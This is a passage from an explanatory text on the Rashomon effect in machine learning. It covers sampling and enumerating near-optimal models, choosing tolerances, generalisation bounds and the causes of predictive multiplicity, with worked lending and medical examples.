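so the Rashomon set is approximately the ellipsoid δᵀHδ ≤ 2θ. This is the shape found earlier for linear regression, where it was exact. To sample from it, a program draws random points from a ball and stretches the ball into the ellipsoid. It can then calculate the true loss of each point and discard any that exceed the tolerance. A 2023 method by Zhong and colleagues approximates the good sparse additive models in this way, with a separate ellipsoid for each choice of features and ranges.

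For some questions, the ellipsoid makes sampling unnecessary. If x lists the ranges that apply to a person, the person's log-odds (the scale on which the contributions add up) can vary by

± √(2θ × xᵀH⁻¹x).

With θ = 0.01 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 8, the log-odds can shift by ±0.4, so a risk of 50% under the best model could be about 40% to 60% under another good one.

Random draws would understate this range. With 20 coefficients, the most extreme of 1,000 uniform draws typically lies only about 63% of the way from the centre to the true limit, because a random point is unlikely to be far out in one particular direction. The sampled range would be roughly 44% to 56%. The formula is more reliable here if the tolerance is small enough for the ellipsoid to fit the true set well.

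### Neural networks

A neural network's loss can have many separate valleys, so an ellipsoid around one solution may miss most of the good networks. No algorithm can list them all, and researchers use three main methods to find some.

The most common method is retraining. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes training the network from scratch with new random starting weights, rejecting it if it performs too poorly, and repeating until there are enough good ones, so every network requires a full training run.

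A second method, which Hsu and Calmon proposed in 2022, starts from a trained network and changes its weights adversarially to push the prediction for a chosen person as far as it can in one direction while keeping the loss within the tolerance. It has the same aim as the second integer program, but it does not guarantee finding the largest possible change. If it fails to reverse a prediction, another network within the tolerance may still do so.

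The third method takes a trained network and switches off a random selection of its neurons, a technique called dropout that many networks also use during training. Each selection produces a slightly different network with almost no extra computation. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) drew 5,000 variants at each of ten dropout rates from networks trained to imitate other networks. On census income data, with dropout rates of up to 3%, ambiguity ranged from 20% to 74%, depending on the rate and on how they trained the imitation. No single variant reversed more than about 10% of the predictions.

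Because the range is so wide, an ambiguity value estimated with dropout is hard to interpret without knowing the dropout rate. A higher rate produces more varied networks, but more of them perform too poorly to belong to the Rashomon set. Dropout may also miss good networks with very different weights, because all the variants are modifications of one network.

Image models raise the same difficulties on a larger scale. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes its method as the first to approximate a Rashomon set for computer vision. The method applies to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples.

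### Which kind of randomness?

Retraining can vary several things at once, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* separates them. The study trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets. Some pools varied only the starting weights, some only the order of the training data, some only the neurons that dropout switched off, and others all three. It then kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best.

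On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually produced the fewest near-optimal networks, because accuracy varied more, but the predictions of those networks had the most ambiguity. Changing only the data order or the dropout produced more near-optimal networks, with more similar predictions. Varying everything at once gave results close to those for starting weights alone. New starting weights also tended to make networks rely on different features, even when they agreed on a prediction.

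The number of good networks in a pool is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. An analyst who fixes the starting weights and reshuffles the data could collect many good networks and wrongly conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

The differences were smaller for images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, ambiguity reached about 50%. The networks were wrong about roughly 14% of the images, so any two of them could disagree on at most about 28%. Different networks must therefore have disagreed on different images, as in the earlier examples where ambiguity was much higher than discrepancy.

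Ambiguity on CIFAR-10 also levelled off as the tolerance rose. According to the study, this suggests that relatively few networks capture most of the variety. That conclusion holds for networks produced by this training procedure, but the study states that its pools do not approximate the full Rashomon set. Ambiguity can also level off because the procedure cannot produce any more new behaviour.

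### Looking for different explanations

Newer samplers are designed to find a few very different models instead of many similar ones. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes one that works with any kind of model and any loss function. It returns a small number of good models with different feature attributions.

Their sampler uses ε-subgradients. For example, the loss L(w) = w² is lowest at w = 0. A straight line through that lowest point, lowered by an allowance of 0.01, stays below the curve everywhere if its slope is between −0.2 and 0.2. The curve has those slopes from w = −0.1 to w = 0.1, which is exactly where the loss is at most 0.01, so the permitted slopes identify the Rashomon set. The slopes match the set this closely only for a bowl-shaped loss. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) describes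 a similar procedure, which gradually raises the allowance up to the tolerance and records the models it reaches.

In tests on artificial data and five real datasets, Li and colleagues' sampler produced at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models. Where the range was wider, the sampler must have used a different kind of model, loss or tolerance, because a sample of the same trees can't have a wider range than the full set. The result is good evidence that a few well-chosen models can show a variety of explanations, but it doesn't measure how much of a particular Rashomon set the sampler covers.

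### What a pool of networks can prove

As with any sample, one good network that contradicts the baseline proves a conflict. But nobody knows the lowest possible error for neural networks, so if a better network is found later, some networks in the pool could stop counting as near-optimal.

Agreement among retrained models supports a narrower claim, about models trained the same way. If a bank retrains its network 100 times with new seeds and all 100 versions approve an applicant, it can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of further versions would refuse. That is useful if the bank plans to retrain every month, because the next model will come from the same procedure. But the applicant's lawyer could search for a network that refuses, using adversarial weight changes or a different training method, and the bank can't infer from its 100 approvals that the search would fail.

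## What does a complete list leave undecided?

If the bank used sparse decision trees instead of neural networks, it could list every near-optimal tree and check whether any would refuse the applicant. TreeFARMS or SORTD would guarantee that no tree was missing. But the guarantee covers only one dataset, depth limit, leaf penalty, tolerance and set of yes-or-no questions. The applicant's lawyer could change any of these and get a different list.

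### Different settings, different lists

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applicants and wants to predict default from age alone.

| Age | Applicants | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 26–30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 31–35 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Over 35 | 60 | 6 | 54 |

The lender considers trees with at most one question, scores them on training error and sets a tolerance of two percentage points. If the only available question is "aged 30 or under?", there are two possible trees. One predicts default for the younger group and repayment for the older one, and makes 7 + 10 = 17 mistakes. The other is a single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone, and makes 33. The second tree falls outside the tolerance, so the complete Rashomon set has one member and no predictions conflict.

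Now the lender adds cut-offs at 25 and 35. Splitting at 25 also makes 17 mistakes, and splitting at 35 makes 19, so the set has three members. They disagree about all 20 applicants aged 26 to 35. Both lists are complete, but with the split at 30 as the baseline, ambiguity is zero on the first and 20% on the second.

A new cut-off can also remove trees from the set. If splitting at 28 made only 14 mistakes, the threshold would fall to 16 and the other three trees would drop out.

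Heile and colleagues point out that analysts often choose cut-offs by training a large ensemble of trees, seeing which cut-offs it uses, and keeping a small number of the best. This method was designed to find one optimal tree, and it does that well, but it is less suitable for finding the whole variety of good trees.

The depth limit can matter just as much. For the 100 points from the first section, all three trees with at most one question get half the points wrong, so they tie for best. Allowing a second question adds the two perfect trees, and then none of the original three qualifies at any tolerance below 50 percentage points.

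Changing the kind of model can create or remove disagreement within the set. The four best linear classifiers for those points disagree about every prediction, but the two perfect trees agree on all of them. Semenova and colleagues allow a hypothesis class to mix several kinds of model. If the class included both lines and trees, the set at zero tolerance would contain only the two trees, so the disagreement between the lines would not be counted.

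Different kinds of model can also rely on different variables in the same real data. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) describes earlier results on the FICO credit data, where logistic regression, a neural network and a random forest reached AUCs of 0.801, 0.792 and 0.757. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Boosted trees relied heavily on an external estimate of risk, but logistic regression relied on the share of their revolving credit that people had used. An analyst who listed only trees could miss the explanation based on credit use.

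The leaf penalty excludes some large but accurate trees. With λ = 0.01, a tree with 16 leaves and an error of 20% has an objective of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.35 of a two-leaf tree with an error of 33%. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by raising the threshold by the largest penalty any model in the class can receive. Trees of depth four have at most 16 leaves, so the threshold here would rise by 0.16, enough to let in many poor trees along with the accurate ones.

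### Choosing the tolerance

*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions two ways to set the tolerance. One is to decide how much extra error is acceptable in practice, and the other is to ask how large a difference the data can detect.

How much error to accept depends on what the set is for. Dai and colleagues advise a company looking for a fairer model to set the tolerance as high as it can accept. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* uses the set as a committee to decide which cases to label next, so its members need to predict well. In one example, the members' average test accuracy rose until the tolerance reached 0.016, then fell. The paper suggests finding this peak with data held back from training, then choosing a slightly larger value to be safe.

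Marx and colleagues take the statistical approach when they advise including the model likely to perform best in use. They suggest estimating the uncertainty in out-of-sample performance with cross-validation, refits on resampled data, or a theoretical bound.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) used a statistical test, rather than the usual fixed tolerance, to decide which models count as near-optimal. They trained 50 neural networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image dataset and network design, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The test could distinguish only two of the 1,000 networks from the best one in their group, even though accuracy on breast ultrasounds differed by as much as 16%. Networks that did well on the validation data often did worse than others on the test data.

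This is good evidence that picking the network with the top validation score is close to picking at random. It is weaker evidence that the networks are equally good, because such tests need a lot of data to detect small differences. If a model gets 90 of 100 test cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 82% to 95%. If it gets 9,000 of 10,000 right, the interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%.

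Comparing two models on the cases where they disagree can be much more sensitive than checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two models are 90% and 88% accurate on the same 1,000 cases, so their intervals overlap, but they disagree on only 40 cases and the better model is right on 30 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. A tolerance based on overlapping intervals may therefore admit models that a direct comparison would show to be worse.

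A wider tolerance strengthens some conclusions and weakens others. If no tree within 5% of the best would approve an applicant, that is stronger evidence against the applicant than if no tree within 1% would. But if some tree would approve the applicant, that is stronger evidence in the applicant's favor the closer the tree is to the best one.

Marx and colleagues plot ambiguity and discrepancy at every tolerance rather than choosing one. In the age example, with the split at 30 as the baseline, ambiguity is 10% at zero tolerance, rises to 20% at two percentage points, and stays there until 16 points, when the single leaf enters the set and raises it to 40%. The plot would show that the choice of tolerance between two and 16 points doesn't affect ambiguity. Where the curve is steep, a single reported figure could be misleading.

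### Training error and true error

A complete list contains every tree with a low enough training error, but the lender needs trees that will predict well for new applicants. How far a tree's training error can be from its error on new applicants depends on whether someone chose the tree before or after seeing the data.

A tree's training error is the average of n zeros and ones, one for each person. If the people are independent draws from the population and someone fixed the tree in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives

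P(true error − training error > t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With 5,000 rows and t = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 5,000 × 0.0004 = −4. Since e⁻⁴ is about 0.018, the chance that the true error exceeds the training error by more than two percentage points is at most about 2%.

That calculation doesn't apply to a tree from a Rashomon set, because the algorithm listed the tree for its low training error, which may be partly luck. Similarly, ten heads in a row is surprising from a person chosen beforehand, but not from the luckiest of a thousand. Any tree in the class could have been listed by luck, so the guarantee has to cover every tree in the class, including the unlisted ones.

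The chance that at least one of N trees exceeds the limit is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N × exp(−2nt²). For this to be e⁻⁴ again, the number of rows must be

n = (ln N + 4) / (2t²).

The count of 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees for 20 features and a depth of four is too small for this purpose. It assumes that each leaf predicts the majority label, which depends on the data, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needs trees whose labels are fixed in advance. If each leaf can have either label, the recursion becomes

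T(d, p) = 2 + p × T(d − 1, p − 1)², with T(0, p) = 2,

and the total rises to about 4.4 × 10²³. The natural logarithm of that number is 54.4, so n = 58.4 / 0.0008, or about 73,000 rows.

With 5,000 rows, the same assurance for all the trees at once requires a margin of about 7.6 percentage points. That is much larger than the usual tolerance of 1–3%, so the bound can't be used to confirm that every listed tree is truly near-optimal. But the bound is pessimistic, because it doesn't account for how often similar trees make the same mistakes. The number of rows it requires also grows slowly with the size of the class. A depth of five allows about 7 × 10⁴⁷ labelled trees but only roughly doubles the number of rows needed, to 143,000.

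The lender can do better by testing the listed trees on fresh data. N is then only the number of trees on the list, because the fresh rows did not affect which trees were listed. For a list of 265,000 trees, about 20,600 fresh rows would be enough. If the lender picks one tree before looking at the fresh rows, 5,000 would be enough.

The list may also omit trees that are truly good but had bad luck on the training data. Donnelly and colleagues prove a bound for this too. Ignoring the leaf penalty, suppose we want every model whose true error is below a certain level. Raising the threshold on training error above that level by

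√( ln(C/δ) / 2n )

captures all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is at least the number of such models. The size of the whole class isn't needed here, because which models are truly good doesn't depend on the sample. With a million truly good trees and 5,000 rows, the addition is 4.1 percentage points for 95% probability. Nobody knows the number of truly good trees, so Donnelly and colleagues estimate it from a separate part of the data.

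### One model in a million

Suppose a lender's list contains a million near-optimal trees and only one rejects a certain applicant. Ordinary ambiguity counts this as a conflict, while a conflict ratio gives it almost no weight.

The argument for counting a tree that rejects the applicant is that the lender could have deployed it. Its training error is within the tolerance, so it is good enough by the lender's own standard. If the lender uses it, the applicant loses the loan, however many other trees would have approved it. Marx and colleagues want people in this position to be able to contest the prediction. A worst-case measure also avoids having to decide how much weight to give each tree.

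But a tree can be near-optimal overall and still predict badly for people like the applicant. Suppose the best tree has an objective of 0.30, the leaf penalty is 0.01 and the tolerance is 5%, so a tree's objective can be up to 0.015 higher. With 1,000 training examples, a tree with one extra question could put five people who all repaid in their own leaf and predict that they will default. The extra leaf adds 0.010 to the objective and the five mistakes add 0.005, so the new tree is just within the tolerance. The algorithm of Heile and colleagues would include it, because it allows either label on a leaf as long as the tree stays within the threshold. The two trees would then give conflicting predictions for a sixth person with the same features, but there would be no good reason to believe the new tree's prediction.

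With a large enough class of models, exceptions like this can make nearly everyone's prediction ambiguous, and ambiguity then no longer helps anyone decide which cases to review. Lockfisch and colleagues instead give each patient a self-consistency score, from 0 for the greatest possible disagreement to 1 for full agreement. A hospital could send the cases with the lowest scores to a doctor. The 50 networks disagreed about only 1.2% of blood cell images in one combination of dataset and network design, but about half of the breast ultrasounds in another. Banerjee and colleagues also summarize the whole set, using its average prediction as the standard that a small ensemble should match.

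The share of trees that approve an applicant depends on which trees are counted as separate. In the age example, the trees that split at 30 and 35 refuse a 28-year-old and the one that splits at 25 approves, so two of the three trees refuse. Now suppose the data also record whether each applicant had a youth account or a youth railcard, and that the people who had each were exactly those aged 25 or under. Two more trees join the set, and both make the same predictions as the split at 25. Three of the five trees now approve, although the lender has learned nothing new about the applicant.

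Semenova and colleagues define the size of a Rashomon set relative to a prior, which gives each model a weight before the data are seen. Counting trees gives them equal weights, so a prediction pattern has more influence if more trees in the class can produce it. Counting each pattern once would remove the effect of the duplicate features, but weighting patterns equally is also an assumption. Ganesh and colleagues weight the models in the set by their posterior probability, which also depends on a prior.

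Lenders don't draw trees at random from a complete list, and ordinary training produces some trees more often than others, so being one of a million trees on the list doesn't give a tree a one-in-a-million chance of being deployed. An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs only one tree on the list that decides differently. The case is strong if that tree also predicts well for similar people, and weak if it predicts poorly for them and is on the list only because they are too few to affect its average error.

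### Why there are many good models

Whether collecting more data would reduce the conflict depends on what caused it. Parikh divides the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

| Kind | Cause | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Too few examples, noisy outcomes | Yes |
| Structural | A loss with several separate minima | No |
| Structural | Important variables missing from the data | No |
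| Procedural | A search that fails to find the best model | No |
| Procedural | A class that excludes the best model | No |

The "yes" for statistical causes needs qualifying, because more data make it easier to tell which of two models is better but needn't reduce a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance to one model. If the tolerance is one percentage point, a model whose true error is half a point above the best will normally stay in the set however many rows the analyst collects. The analyst has to reduce the tolerance as well to benefit fully from the extra data.

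Noise also limits what more data can do. If an applicant has a 51% chance of repaying, predicting default instead of repayment reduces the expected number of correct predictions by only 0.02. Many more records would confirm the 51%, but the choice between the two predictions would still have just as little effect on overall accuracy.

Parikh also describes an indirect effect of noise, from a 2023 paper by Semenova and colleagues. Noise makes training error a less reliable estimate of true error, so analysts choose simpler model classes to avoid fitting random patterns in the sample. Simpler classes tend to have larger Rashomon ratios, though not necessarily more near-optimal models.

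Complete enumeration removes one of the procedural causes. If the conflict arose only because a greedy algorithm kept stopping at different mediocre trees, the full list would show that better ones exist. But enumeration can't remove the effect of restricting the class. Parikh notes that a restriction may exclude the true relationship and leave many equally poor approximations, or keep the true relationship and exclude its rivals. The four lines for the 100 points are an example of the first case. More data from the same population would leave them tied, but allowing trees of depth two would resolve the conflict.

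Missing variables are harder to deal with. Suppose half of a group of patients took a drug, and 60% of those who took it recovered, compared with 40% of the others. If the patients chose whether to take it, the two halves may have differed in ways nobody recorded. We don't know how many of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, or how many of the untreated would have recovered with it. Without further assumptions, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if everyone took the drug, and from 20% to 70% if nobody did, so the drug's average effect could be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. A larger sample would let us estimate the 60% and the 40% more precisely, but the range would still be 100 points wide.

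Economists call this partial identification. Parikh argues that it is a special case of the Rashomon effect in which the tolerance is zero, because every value in the range fits the observed data equally well.

### Arbitrary choices and competing explanations

Lockfisch and colleagues argue that when several models are equally good by the developer's own measure, the developer has no self-interested reason to prefer one of them. If the developer uses a random seed to choose, a patient's diagnosis may depend on that seed.

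A choice among near-optimal models need not be arbitrary. A lender might pick the tree with the fewest questions so that its staff can check each decision by hand. Marx and colleagues support using a second criterion like this when it is a genuine goal, but not when it serves only to break the tie. A refused applicant can still object to the lender's reason, but that is a different complaint from having been refused by chance.

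Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices into three types. Developers make intentional choices knowing their effects, conventional choices because they are popular or convenient, and arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, without knowing how they will affect the model. Most real choices are a mixture. Enumeration makes the seed irrelevant, but the whole list still depends on the leaf penalty. An analyst who sets the penalty to 0.01 because other people do has made a largely conventional choice.

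How much arbitrariness matters also depends on what other chances a person has. Ganesh and colleagues compare hiring, where someone rejected by one company can apply to another, with law and medicine, where there is often only one decision. Some randomness in hiring may even help, because if every employer used the same model, they would all reject the same people.

Xin and colleagues found only one near-optimal tree for the congressional voting data, which rules out others only for the settings they used. Even a model with no near-optimal alternatives can be a poor basis for decisions, for example if it predicts arrests when the court cares about crimes.

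The Rashomon effect began as a problem about explanations. Rudin recalls Breiman's two statisticians, whose models of the same data lead to different conclusions about nature. Marx and colleagues describe two classifiers that make identical predictions for every training point but differ in which feature matters. Anyone who checked only for conflicting predictions would miss this difference. Combining the models may not help because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, many different ensembles may fit the data equally well.

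A claim that holds for every model on a complete list can still fail when someone measures a new variable. Donnelly and colleagues show this with the FICO data. When the only feature was the percentage of a person's credit accounts with a balance, it seemed clearly important for predicting default. Once they added other features, the range for its importance included zero, though the external risk estimate remained important. To allow for unmeasured variables, they widen the Rashomon set by an amount that reflects how much those variables might matter. The analyst has to supply that amount because it can't be estimated from the data.

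D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, suggests turning to knowledge of the subject when models with the same accuracy use the data in very different ways. Sometimes this means running an experiment. Suppose a survey finds that people who sleep badly have more headaches, but that the link disappears among people with the same level of stress. Poor sleep might cause stress, which then causes headaches, or stress might cause both. The two explanations can fit the survey equally well, even with a million more responses. To tell them apart, researchers could help some randomly chosen people sleep better, because their headaches should become less frequent only if the first explanation is right.
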